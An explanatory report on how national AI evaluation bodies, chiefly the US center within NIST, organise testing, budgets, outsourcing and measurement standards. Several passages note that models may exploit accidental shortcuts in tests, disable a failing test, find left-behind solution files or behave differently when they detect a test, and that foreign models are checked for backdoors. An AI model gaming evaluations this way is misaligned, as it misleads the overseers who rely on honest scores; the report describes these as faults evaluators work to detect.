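# How national AI evaluation bodies use outside laboratories and consortia

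## What national AI evaluation bodies do and why they need outside help

A national AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests AI systems for a government, or organises their testing. The first opened in the United Kingdom and the United States in 2023, and by early 2026 around ten governments had one. They work mostly on the most capable general-purpose models. Governments mostly want to know about security, such as whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. The bodies are small compared with the companies whose models they test, so universities, specialist firms, other agencies and standards institutes (national bodies for measurement science) do much of their work. Some of this work happens in consortia, which are groups of organisations that follow one research plan under terms set by a public body.

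### From a question to a report

An AI evaluation is a test of how well a model performs some task, usually to compare it with other models. For example, a ministry might want to know whether a new model could break into ordinary business software without human help. Evaluators would first turn the question into a test set, such as 100 small programs, each with one known security flaw and one secret file that nobody can read without exploiting the flaw. The model would get each program on a sealed-off computer, with some standard tools and a time limit, and would pass the task if it returned the contents of the secret file. If it passed 62 of the tasks, it would score 62%. The evaluators would report that score along with the version of the model, the tools, the time limit and their view of what the result means for the ministry's question.

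Each of these steps can go wrong. If the 100 programs were on the internet when the developer (the company that builds the model) trained the model, it may be recalling the answers, which is a good reason to keep test sets private. In July 2026, the US standards institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced a platform that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, as Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. A model can also pass without the skill being tested if it reaches the secret file by a route that the evaluators accidentally left open. The evaluation body inside NIST (the "US center" from here on) has published research on cheating in tests of AI agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps.

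The score is also only an estimate. With $n$ tasks and a pass rate of $p$, its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, here 4.9 percentage points, so the model's true pass rate on programs of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 72%. The test would give little basis for ranking this model above one that passed 55 tasks, because the standard error of the 7-point gap is itself about 7 points (treating the two sets of results as independent). Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. These calculations assume that the 100 programs are a random sample of the software the ministry cares about, which is rarely true. In AI 800-3, NIST argues that evaluations of language models are more statistically valid when evaluators explicitly adopt a statistical model for analysing the results.

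### Methods, tests and decisions

Even a precise score does not determine what anyone should do about it. Writing the method, running the test and deciding how to act on the result are separate jobs, and most national bodies are responsible for only the first two. In the invented case, the third job would mean setting the pass rate at which a model counts as dangerous, and then delaying its release, restricting who can use it or refusing to buy it.

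In US car safety, by contrast, one agency does all three jobs. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, analyses and shares the data, and sets national standards, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of November 8 carried by ABC News.

The US center has no comparable power. None of the tasks listed on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* allows it to hold a model back. The center develops guidelines with the rest of NIST, makes voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators, and leads unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including for backdoors (hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model) and for foreign influence on their users.

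The center also does not decide which models deserve the closest attention. President Trump gave that decision to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order sets up a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyber operations, and a threshold above which the NSA director designates a model a "covered frontier model". NIST's director is only consulted on the design of the process. The designation does not block a model's release, since developers choose whether to take part and the order expressly creates no licensing or preclearance requirement.

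Other people therefore make the decisions that follow from the center's tests. The developer decides whether to release a model, and in federal purchasing the buyer decides whether to buy it. The center has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when that agency procures AI for its USAi service. A body that cannot compel anyone depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, and that affects the kind of help it has to look for.

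### Where the bodies sit

Governments have put these bodies in three kinds of place. The US center is inside NIST, a standards institute that has long experience of measurement, accredits laboratories (formally recognises them as competent to carry out particular tests), and writes guidelines that companies follow voluntarily. The center can turn a testing method into a NIST guideline without going outside the institute.

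The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. This puts it close to the ministers who use its results but further from measurement science, because the country's standards institute, the National Physical Laboratory, is a separate organisation.

France divided the work among existing agencies through its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA), inaugurated on January 31, 2025. LNE (2025) lists four members: ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency; Inria, the computer science institute; PEReN, a government office with expertise in digital regulation; and LNE itself, the national measurement and testing laboratory. Two other government bodies, the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security and the Directorate General for Enterprise, lead the institute. Its missions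 are to evaluate models, secure advanced ones and support regulation.

The French arrangement, INESIA, draws on four organisations that already had staff and equipment. When it opened, LNE, one of the four, counted more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems over more than 15 years. Those evaluations cover language processing, image processing and robotics, and many of them must predate the models that now worry governments. The drawback of the arrangement is that somebody has to coordinate four organisations with other work to do.

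Other governments have mostly chosen some version of these three:

- Canada opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 inside the federal innovation ministry, with part of the research at the National Research Council and at CIFAR, a research charity.
- Japan opened its institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency under the economy ministry.
- South Korea followed in November 2024, with an institute inside a state research organisation, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute.
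- Singapore gave the role in May 2024 to an existing university centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University.
- India announced in January 2025 a central hub that would share out research among universities and other institutions.
- The EU AI Office, which dates from 2024, is part of the European Commission and helps to enforce the AI Act, the EU's law on AI. It is the main exception to the rule about decisions: from August 2026 the Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models, so a test can lead to a penalty.

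All of these except India belonged to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science in February 2026. Its ten members at the time included Australia, Kenya, the United States, the United Kingdom and France, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

### The US center's three names

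The US center has had three names in three years. It began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and signed agreements with the developers Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, a wiki page with a machine-written summary. In June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST, but the new name dropped "safety", and the new mandate stressed security, voluntary standards and service as industry's main point of contact in government. Lutnick could make the change alone because no statute established the center. A bill to do so passed the House Science Committee only in June 2026, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The third name probably comes from an executive order of September 29, 2026,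 which replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" across the executive branch and was announced the same day in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By October 12 the press was calling the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, for example in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). This last change seems to affect only the wording. The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever existing US law calls artificial intelligence, as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, and the sentence that makes the center industry's point of contact is the same as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

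### How small the bodies are

The US center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November 2026. That puts UK AISI's budget at roughly $80 million. The EA Crux Project also lists the US center's initial budget as $10 million, so it appears that its funding has not grown with its list of tasks.

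The ratio probably overstates the gap between the two governments. Other US agencies pay for their own testing, such as the classified cyber assessments under the June 2026 order, and the center's $10 million presumably does not include that spending. The center can also call on NIST staff. France is even harder to compare, because a fair figure for INESIA would have to include whatever share of its four members' budgets goes to AI evaluation. The $10 million does indicate how much the US center can do with its own staff. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads (an assumption to give a sense of scale), the entire budget pays for 40 specialists and leaves nothing for computers.

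### Four things the bodies lack

Specialists are the most obvious shortage. Testing whether a model helps someone make a chemical weapon requires a chemist who understands such weapons, an engineer who can get the best performance out of the model, and a statistician or someone with similar skills. Cybersecurity, biology and foreign influence each need their own experts. Forty people would struggle to cover all these fields even if they stayed, and the US center has had trouble keeping its leaders. It hired a director in April 2026 and lost them within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. The center could also lose three senior officials, a large loss for an organisation its size. In October Reuters relayed a report that the administration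 planned to move them to the White House, which a White House official attributed to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

The second shortage is of test methods, and money alone would not fix it. Many of the questions that governments ask have no settled test. One of the most important is how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it, which is called uplift. The invented software test cannot answer that because it measures the model working alone. A proper uplift study compares people with and without the model, on a task close enough to the dangerous one to be informative but safe enough to run. In late 2026 NIST was still working out how to do this, and its draft guide to uplift evaluations was open for public comment until February 22, 2027. Even for automated tests, which need no human subjects, the international network's February 2026 publication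 listed open questions alongside the practices its members agreed on. University departments and firms that have been running uplift studies have some of the missing knowledge, so evaluation bodies go to them for methods as well as labour.

The third need is computing power. An evaluator who runs the 100 software tasks ten times each, to see how much the results vary, with each of five combinations of tools and time limits, must complete 5,000 runs, each of which may last an hour. Halving the standard error by quadrupling the number of tasks raises the total to 20,000, for one model and one question. Evaluators usually run a closed model on the developer's own machines. With an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, they can avoid depending on the developer only if they have enough hardware to run it themselves. The US center has tested several open-weight models,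 including DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

The last shortage is access to models before release, when a finding can still change what the developer does. In the United States, this access depends on the developer's consent. The June 2026 order provides for government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Thirty days is enough for the software test in the example, but probably too short to design an uplift study, recruit participants and run it, unless the evaluators have the method and participants ready beforehand. Nobody needs the developer's permission to test an open-weight model after its release, but an evaluator who waits until then gets the model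 at the same time as everyone else. The US center completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 after Z.ai released the model on June 16, 2026, so any weakness it found was in a model that was already public.

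## Deciding what to do in-house and what to buy

An evaluation body that is short of specialists, methods, computers and model access has to choose which parts of each evaluation to do itself. The common advice is to keep work that involves secrets or examining the model's internals, and to buy or borrow most of the rest. This seems roughly right, but bought work also takes staff time, because someone at the body has to be able to judge its quality. That is a serious constraint for the US center, whose $10 million a year pays for only about 22 people.

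### What to consider

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for choosing who builds a test. The first step is to rule out anyone without the necessary expertise, security clearance, model access or money. The next is to consider which of the remaining candidates would be quickest, which are independent enough given how bad the risk is, and whether a public body would notice if the finished test did not work. These criteria apply fairly well to running tests too. For a small body, the most important considerations are probably secrecy, how often the task recurs, whether it needs special facilities, and whether the body could recognise bad work.

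Some tests depend on classified material, such as data on engineered pathogens. Firms can get clearances for some staff, but Thurnherr and colleagues think large-scale classified work is difficult in the private sector, and impossible with the most sensitive material. They also warn against overestimating how much of the work is secret. For example, evaluators can assess biological risk by testing how well a model troubleshoots laboratory methods, which requires no clearance.

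How often a body needs a skill matters because an employee costs the same in a quiet month as in a busy one. If, for illustration, a contractor charges 50% more per month than an employee costs, hiring is cheaper when there are more than eight months of work a year. Most bodies would easily have that much work for engineers who run tests, but never for an expert in one family of toxins. The argument is stronger for facilities, since a $10 million biology laboratory would be a poor purchase if it stood empty for most of the year.

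The body's ability to recognise bad work is easier to overlook. If a contractor built the invented test of 100 small programs, two engineers could check it in about a week by solving ten of the tasks themselves and looking for shortcuts to the secret files. An uplift study is much harder to check. If the people working without the model happened to be unusually skilled, the model would look less helpful than it is, and the body might not be able to tell from the report. Repeating the study would cost about as much as the original. Good documentation, established methods and replication by other researchers make checking easier, but new kinds of test often lack them.

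### Task by task

Whether a public body should design a test itself depends heavily on the subject. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that public bodies themselves build any test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, because it may need classified information and extensive access to the model. For uplift studies that use only unclassified biology, they recommend that public bodies fund several outside groups and perhaps require developers to build tests that others can verify. They recommend the same approach for cyber misuse when evaluators need only the model's outputs, because many people outside government understand computer security.

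There is more dispute over who should run the tests. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from nine evaluation regimes in other industries. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those in which evaluators can see some or all of a model's internals. For "black-box" tests, in which evaluators see only the model's outputs, it suggests that a private market under public oversight may be more efficient. On that advice, the 100 software tasks would go to a firm.

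That makes sense for a test the body needs once, but many tests recur with every important model. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST planned to publish 4 rapid-testing reports on frontier models in 2027 and 5 a year from 2029. If Congress increased the US center's funding, it planned to publish 8 in 2027 and 12 a year from 2029. At one report a month, running tests is a permanent job. Staff also learn what is wrong with a test by running it. They have to try different tools and set-ups to get a model's best performance, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it guessed the answer or failed because the question was faulty.

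Expert grading is needed when a model gives free-text answers, such as advice on a chemical synthesis, that only someone who knows the field can score. A body needs many kinds of expert for a few days each, so it makes sense to buy their time or borrow them from other agencies. The work is also fairly easy to check, because staff can give two graders the same answers and see how often they agree, or mix in answers that a trusted expert has already scored.

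Evaluation bodies have the strongest reason to use outside laboratories for wet-lab studies, in which people handle real biological materials with or without a model's help. The biology work that NIST lists for the US center concerns computational capabilities, such as predicting and designing biological molecules, which a body can test without a laboratory. Thurnherr and colleagues expect uplift studies to be fairly cheap to develop, but that judgement covers the design, and a wet-lab study also needs participants, supervision and laboratory time. Because such a study is expensive to repeat, the body needs at least one biologist of its own to review the design before it begins.

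Secure hosting means keeping a copy of a closed model where outsiders cannot steal it, so that evaluators can examine its weights (the trained numbers inside it). An evaluation body may need this only occasionally, the facility is expensive, and a theft could have severe consequences. Borrowing another agency's facility therefore looks better than building one or trusting an ordinary contractor.

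Evaluation bodies should interpret results in-house. Developers hold the data, logs and model access that evaluations need, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that this gives them considerable control over what gets tested and how people interpret the results. A government that wants its own view needs its own staff to interpret the results, and they need to know how the test was made, because a score can be hard to interpret without that. A body that buys a test should insist on full documentation and ideally have a staff member follow the work as it happens.

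### What a fully staffed US center would cost

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, published a cost model for the US center in 2026. IFP estimates that a limited center, able to run basic evaluations and set baseline standards, would need $26 million a year. A center equipped for all the preparedness work in the administration's AI Action Plan would need at least $84 million. IFP talked to people at leading evaluation organisations and compared the model's staffing with that of bodies such as UK AISI.

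An employee costs about $350,000 a year in this model, which is a salary of $195,200 multiplied by 1.8 to cover benefits and indirect costs. IFP then adds 10% for other overhead. Outside contracts and grants come to 10% of staff plus overhead, and computing to 8%. If $S$ is the cost of staff and $c$ is the rate for contracts, the total budget is

$$T = 1.1\,S\,(1 + c + 0.08).$$

With $c$ at 10%, a budget of $84 million divides into about $71 million for staff and overhead, $7 million for contracts and $6 million for computing. Dividing the staff cost by $350,000 gives 185 people. The table repeats the calculation for other budgets, and for contracts at 30%. The $26 million and $84 million totals are IFP's, and the table's other figures are calculated from IFP's percentages.

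| Annual budget | People, contracts at 10% | Contracts | Computing | People, contracts at 30% | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 22 | $0.8 million | $0.7 million | 19 | $2.2 million |
| $26 million | 57 | $2.2 million | $1.8 million | 49 | $5.7 million |
| $84 million | 185 | $7.1 million | $5.7 million | 158 | $18.3 million |

IFP's appendix allows a partial check. It prices four groups of tasks:

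- developing evaluations and standards, $24.6 million
- monitoring the field and running evaluations, $13.7 million
- sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry, $10.2 million
- bringing AI expertise into government, $3.5 million

These add up to $52.0 million, or about 149 people. A headcount of 185 leaves another 36 for leadership and support, or one for every four specialists, but IFP says it assumed roughly one for every six to ten. At IFP's ratio, the headcount would be 164 to 174 and the total would be $74 million to $79 million. The stated percentages therefore do not account for the last $5–10 million, and 185 people is probably a slight overestimate.

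Pay makes a larger difference. The 34 posts NIST requested in its 2027 budget have an average salary of about $146,000. With the same multiplier of 1.8, each would cost $262,000, and $10 million would pay for 29 people instead of 22. But the center might not be able to attract people with the right skills at that salary.

IFP gives the center's current funding as $15 million, while most sources give $10 million. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and IFP adds half of a two-year, $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computer systems. That award is a loan, which agencies usually have to repay within five years, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security. By November 2025, NIST had received almost 60% of the award and 20% had been repaid, though it was unclear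 from which account. A loan is a poor basis for hiring permanent staff, so $10 million is the better figure for planning.

The administration asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to IFP's limited version. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the request at $28 million. A month into that fiscal year, the allocation was still $10 million, according to ABC News.

### The price of secure computing

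The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research organisation, gives a higher estimate for an enlarged center. Its *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which uses funding figures from mid-2025, puts running costs at $67–155 million a year and setup costs at a further $155–275 million. The center would have 80 to 150 technical staff, compared with IFP's 149 specialists, so staff numbers do not explain the higher cost.

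Secure computing probably accounts for much of the difference. FAS wants the center to be able to hold the weights of the most advanced models and test them with very sensitive data, such as nuclear weapons designs. It would need only 128 to 512 specialised AI chips, compared with the 16,000 Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B. The hard part would be protecting them from foreign intelligence services, to a standard that FAS says no existing data centre or AI company meets. IFP's $5.7 million a year for computing could rent a useful amount of ordinary capacity but would not build such a facility. The set-up cost alone is two to three times IFP's entire annual budget for an equipped center.

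FAS suggests that the center could start by using classified computing facilities at the Department of Energy's laboratories, and later keep only the most sensitive work in a secure facility of its own. Borrowing saves enough that an evaluation body should probably build its own facility only if it often needs model weights. FAS thinks a body that can neither borrow nor build could not hold a model's internals without an unacceptable risk of theft. That would rule out some of the tests that Stein and colleagues most want public bodies to do.

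### Whether contracts can stay near 10%

IFP's allowance for contracts, which is 10% of staff and overhead costs or 8.5% of the total budget, looks low beside two other budgets. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* proposes $59.2 million for the center: 100 employees at $342,000 each, $5 million for computing, and $20 million (34% of the total) for contracts, grants, events and travel. In NIST's request for an extra $16.1 million, 37% is for research contracts, grants and services from outside the federal government, compared with 32% for pay and benefits. Both shares are imprecise measures of spending on outside evaluation, since the first includes travel and the second may include ordinary commercial services. But even if IFP's rate were 30% instead of 10%, contracts would be 22% of its total budget, still well below both.

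The nature of the work also suggests spending more than 10% of the budget on contracts. IFP expects much of the research on backdoors and resistance to attack to happen outside government, and other agencies to help develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Neither IFP's appendix nor the plan in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* has a separate line for wet-lab studies, so the contracts budget would have to cover those too. With a total budget of $10 million a year, about $850,000 would go to contracts, and one substantial study could use that up.

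Raising the rate to 30% would leave an $84 million center with 27 fewer people than its current 185 and another $11 million of outside work. Keeping all 185 would raise the budget to $98 million. Exchanging staff for outside work seems reasonable for a center of that size. A $10 million center, however, would lose three of its 22 people, leaving perhaps 16 specialists for all its fields after allowing for managers and support staff. Two resignations could then leave nobody who understood the biology contracts. Each employee would also have three times as much bought work to oversee, about $115,000 a year instead of $38,000.

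Unchecked work can do a lot of damage. Suppose a firm delivers the test of 100 programs, and 20 of them have an accidental shortcut to the secret file. A model that uses all 20 shortcuts and solves 42 of the other 80 tasks scores 62%, but it passes only 52.5% of the sound tasks. Adding more tasks would not fix the score if a fifth of the new ones had shortcuts too. An engineer who read the model's logs would probably notice the shortcuts within a day. A body without such an engineer would report 62% to the ministry and have no reason to doubt the same firm's next test.

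An evaluation body might not have many other firms to turn to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a growing market that still has only a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, which often focus on particular risks. A body seeking a second opinion on a biology test might have only one or two candidates.

One way around the shortage would be a federally funded research and development center, a private organisation that works long-term for a government sponsor and can pay more than the civil service. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes one for the Department of Commerce. A small version would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and recent centers took about 18 months to set up. Federal rules require the sponsor to show that it has enough expertise to evaluate the center's work,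 and FAS would have an expanded US center oversee it. The Department of Energy has found it difficult to oversee its own research centers. It tightened its oversight after concerns about how it managed them, and then faced complaints of micromanagement.

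## How standards institutes set the methods that others use

An evaluation body can check a contractor's work more easily if the contract names a published method. If the method requires the contractor to record the model's version and keep some tasks back for the final score, the body can check whether it did. Without a published method, the two sides have to argue about what a good test is. Standards institutes routinely write methods for others to use. NPL explains in *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* that each country has one national institute for metrology, the science of measurement. The institute maintains the country's measurement standards, and other laboratories can trace their results to those standards with a stated uncertainty. NIST, NPL and LNE do this for the United States, the United Kingdom and France, and all three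 now work on AI.

### What carries over from physical measurement

A standards institute can supply four things that a laboratory needs to test drinking water for lead. The first three are a definition of the quantity (such as micrograms of lead per litre), a written procedure for preparing and measuring the sample, and a way to calculate the uncertainty of the result. The fourth is reference material (water with a known lead content), which the laboratory uses to check that its instruments read correctly.

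Definitions carry over well to AI, and evaluators badly need them. Suppose a model solves one of the 100 invented programs on 30% of its attempts. If the evaluators average over many attempts, that program contributes 0.3 to the number of passes. If they allow five attempts and count any success, it contributes $1-0.7^5$, or 0.83, on average. If they require at least three successes in five, it contributes 0.16. A government concerned about attackers who can easily retry should look at the 0.83, while a business that wants dependable software should look at the 0.16. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members are evaluation bodies, advises evaluators to choose the calculation that fits what they want to measure and to document it.

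Evaluators also have not agreed on their terms, even when they work closely together. The International Network uses "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, but notes that others often call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole testing activity. It calls getting a model to perform well enough to measure its abilities "capability elicitation", while NIST calls this "performance optimisation", although the US center belongs to both organisations.

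Written procedures are useful in AI evaluation as well as in water testing, although a model is less stable than a water sample. Companies that host the same open-weight model may limit the length of its input differently or store its weights less precisely to save memory. These choices can change what the model can do, so a procedure has to require evaluators to record the provider and settings as well as the model's name. Answers can vary between runs even at temperature zero, a setting meant to make them as predictable as possible. Unlike a water sample, a model may also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test.

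Standard methods for measuring uncertainty only partly carry over to AI evaluation. Calculating a standard error is routine, and NIST's AI 800-3 offers more precise methods for many cases. But these methods do not cover the gap between the test programs and the software a ministry uses, and no standards institute can yet quantify the uncertainty this gap creates. NIST's list of open problems in AI measurement includes results "unjustifiably generalized beyond the test setting" and the question of how well tests before a model's release predict what happens afterwards.

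Reference material is the hardest part to reproduce in AI evaluation. A water laboratory can buy a sample with a known lead content, and the sample works just as well if everyone knows what that content is. A published AI test set loses its value once models train on it, and other laboratories can't use a private one to check their own work. There is also no unit for measuring hacking skill.

NPL proposes standard datasets and wants to adapt traceability to AI by documenting where a system's data came from and what happened to it. That could work well for software that reads medical images, and medicine is one of the two fields where NPL plans to develop its first examples. It would be less useful for a general-purpose model whose developer keeps the training data secret.

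### From a workshop to a standard

AI 800-2 is the method furthest along in NIST's process. It is a guide to automated benchmark evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. For the guide, the US center drew on its experience of evaluating models with US companies and on research elsewhere in NIST. It also held a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, alongside the AI conference NeurIPS. NIST says network members, companies and technical organisations discussed good practice and open questions at the meeting.

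The center published the draft of AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026, and gave the public 60 days to comment, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It asked which practices were established and which were emerging, what was missing, and when other kinds of test would be more useful. It did not plan to publish the comments, so outsiders will find it hard to tell how those comments change the text. As of early December 2026, eight months after the comment period closed, AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft, since NIST lists no final version among the center's publications.

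The guide will be voluntary once NIST finishes it. A formal standard comes from a standards development organisation, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where experts from many countries and companies have to agree on the text, which usually takes years. NIST is trying to shorten this process and involve people who would not normally sit on a standards committee. To do so, it develops "zero drafts" with public comment before a standards organisation begins its own work. In slides dated March 27, 2026, NIST (2026) reported outlines for two zero drafts, one on testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and the other on documenting datasets and models. NIST still had to write and revise the full drafts before anyone could submit them to a standards organisation.

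For the testing draft, NIST's *Outline* puts specific test methods in an appendix because they vary widely and some are immature. This seems sensible, since a committee can probably agree on what "validation" means, but if it standardised a particular test of hacking ability, the test might be too easy by the time the standard appeared. NIST also asked reviewers to comment on a map of the main concepts and on how the draft would fit with existing international guidance on AI testing.

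NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* describes a four-stage method that an organisation can use to design its own assessment. NIST announced the draft on August 7, 2026, and took comments until October 6. Under the framework, the organisation picks a set of "events" and "tools" that produce data about the concepts it wants to measure. This flexibility lets the framework cover almost any AI system, but two organisations could follow it faithfully and produce results that can't be compared.

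### What evaluators have to do

AI 800-2 has three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It covers both language models and agents. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at developers, outside evaluators and organisations that use AI.

On February 13, 2026, two weeks after the AI 800-2 draft came out, NIST announced that the International Network had published a list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations. NIST called the agreement preliminary and said it reflected much of the center's own work, including AI 800-2. In July the network published its longer guide for outside evaluators, which builds on the draft.

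Under the July guide, evaluators begin by writing down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. They then look for an existing benchmark that measures it. They inspect some of the questions by hand and reject the benchmark if it is so easy or so hard that it can't distinguish the models they want to compare. Under the principles in AI 800-2, the test should allow fair comparisons, resemble real use as far as practical, and keep costs under control.

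These principles can conflict. Giving every model the same prompt makes a comparison look fair, but a prompt that suits one model may understate another's ability. The network responds by applying the same grading criteria to every model and letting the prompts differ when the purpose is to measure each model's best performance.

The advice with the largest effect on scores is to adjust the test on different tasks from those used for the reported score. Evaluators usually try several prompts and settings before choosing one. If ten prompts were equally good, and chance moved each one's score by about 3 points, the best of the ten scores would be about 4.6 points too high on average. The International Network considers reporting such a score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work. It recommends using two to five tasks for early exploration, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning,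 and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. Nobody should look at this last group during tuning.

That split makes the score from a small test much less precise. Of the 100 programs, perhaps 25 would be left for the final score, which would raise the standard error of a 62% pass rate from 4.9 points to 9.7. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 81%. The evaluation body would have to buy 400 programs to get back to 4.9 points. But the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and the network adds that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. Tuning on 20 programs and scoring on 80 would give a standard error of 5.4 points, which looks like a better use of the money.

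The rest of the advice is mostly about finding mistakes. Evaluators should start with small runs and compare the results with published scores, in case the model is running in a degraded form. They should keep full logs and record the exact version of the test code. If a language model does the grading, people should grade a sample of the same answers to check it. Evaluators also need to read transcripts, because a model may have looked up the answers online, disabled a test it was failing or found a solution file that someone left behind.

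The guide leaves open whether a cheaper version of an evaluation that uses less computing power still counts as good practice, and which steps an evaluator with little money should do first. These may be the most pressing questions for a body the size of the US center. Researchers also do not know how to measure whether a model has recognised a test when its output does not mention it.

The guide is also narrow. The International Network deliberately left out how to build new tests, how to interpret results, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of uplift. It also left out agents, though it thinks many of the practices apply to them, and it refers readers to AI 800-2 and other guides for the rest. It chose automated tests of existing questions partly because new outside evaluators will probably run these first, but governments often need the harder kinds of evaluation.

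### A draft on measuring uplift

When the center released AI 800-2, it said it expected to write guidelines for other types of evaluation. On November 24, 2026, it released a draft guideline for uplift studies, which compare people working with and without a model. The draft is Special Publication 2400-801, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, which uses "SI" for "Super Intelligence" in line with the September order. The public can comment until February 22, 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

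Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. A common definition matters because "without the model" could mean with no help, with a web search or with last year's model. If 20% of people completed a laboratory task with a web search, 30% with an older model and 35% with the new one, the new model's uplift would be 15 percentage points against the search and 5 against the older model. Both figures would be correct, but a ministry could draw opposite conclusions from them.

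The choice also determines what the study costs. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates of the two groups, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the comparison with a web search needs about 135 people in each group, and the comparison with the older model needs about 1,370. Few evaluation bodies could recruit the 2,740 suitable people that the second comparison needs in total for a biology study. Several bodies could combine smaller studies, but only if they all used the same comparison. A guide that did nothing more than set a standard comparison would therefore still be useful.

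### Testing models on hidden data

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), launched on July 27, 2026, addresses the problem with reference material. NIST keeps the test data and has models brought to it, instead of sending the data to other laboratories. The programme belongs to NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, not to the US center. According to the announcement by NIST (2026), it works like this:

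1. A data provider submits an original dataset that others cannot get at, with a task to perform on it.
2. NIST holds the data in a "sequestered" environment, closed to the people whose models it will test, and supplies common metrics and scoring.
3. A model provider submits a model. Any model that works with the programme's software interface and meets its criteria is eligible, as reported in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.
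4. The model performs the task on data that its provider has not seen.
5. The data provider receives measurements of how well the leading models do its task. The model provider learns how well its model did, and how it compares with others on the same data.

Laboratories and developers both have to accept a participation agreement, and both have a reason to join. A genomics laboratory, for example, could find out which model reads its images best without publishing them. A developer gets a comparison that its competitors cannot dismiss by saying its model was trained on the test.

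The first three tasks are in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and all involve analysing images. NIST scheduled testing to begin in August 2026, according to its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. It plans four phases. In the first, NIST accepts only a few outside models and tasks while it improves the process with collaborators. Later phases add applications, datasets, methods and models, and the programme then grows continuously. PYMNTS also reported that NIST warned against reading too much into the early results, because they come from so few datasets and tasks.

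Even with hidden data, a provider could submit ten versions of a model and advertise the best score. Unless the rules limited submissions, it would gain the same 4.6 points as the evaluators who tried ten prompts. If a developer ran its model on its own servers, the images would have to go there, so their secrecy would depend partly on the agreement. Still, the arrangement would suit security tests well, because an agency could have models measured on sensitive material without giving that material to the developers, although none of the first three tasks is close to such a test.

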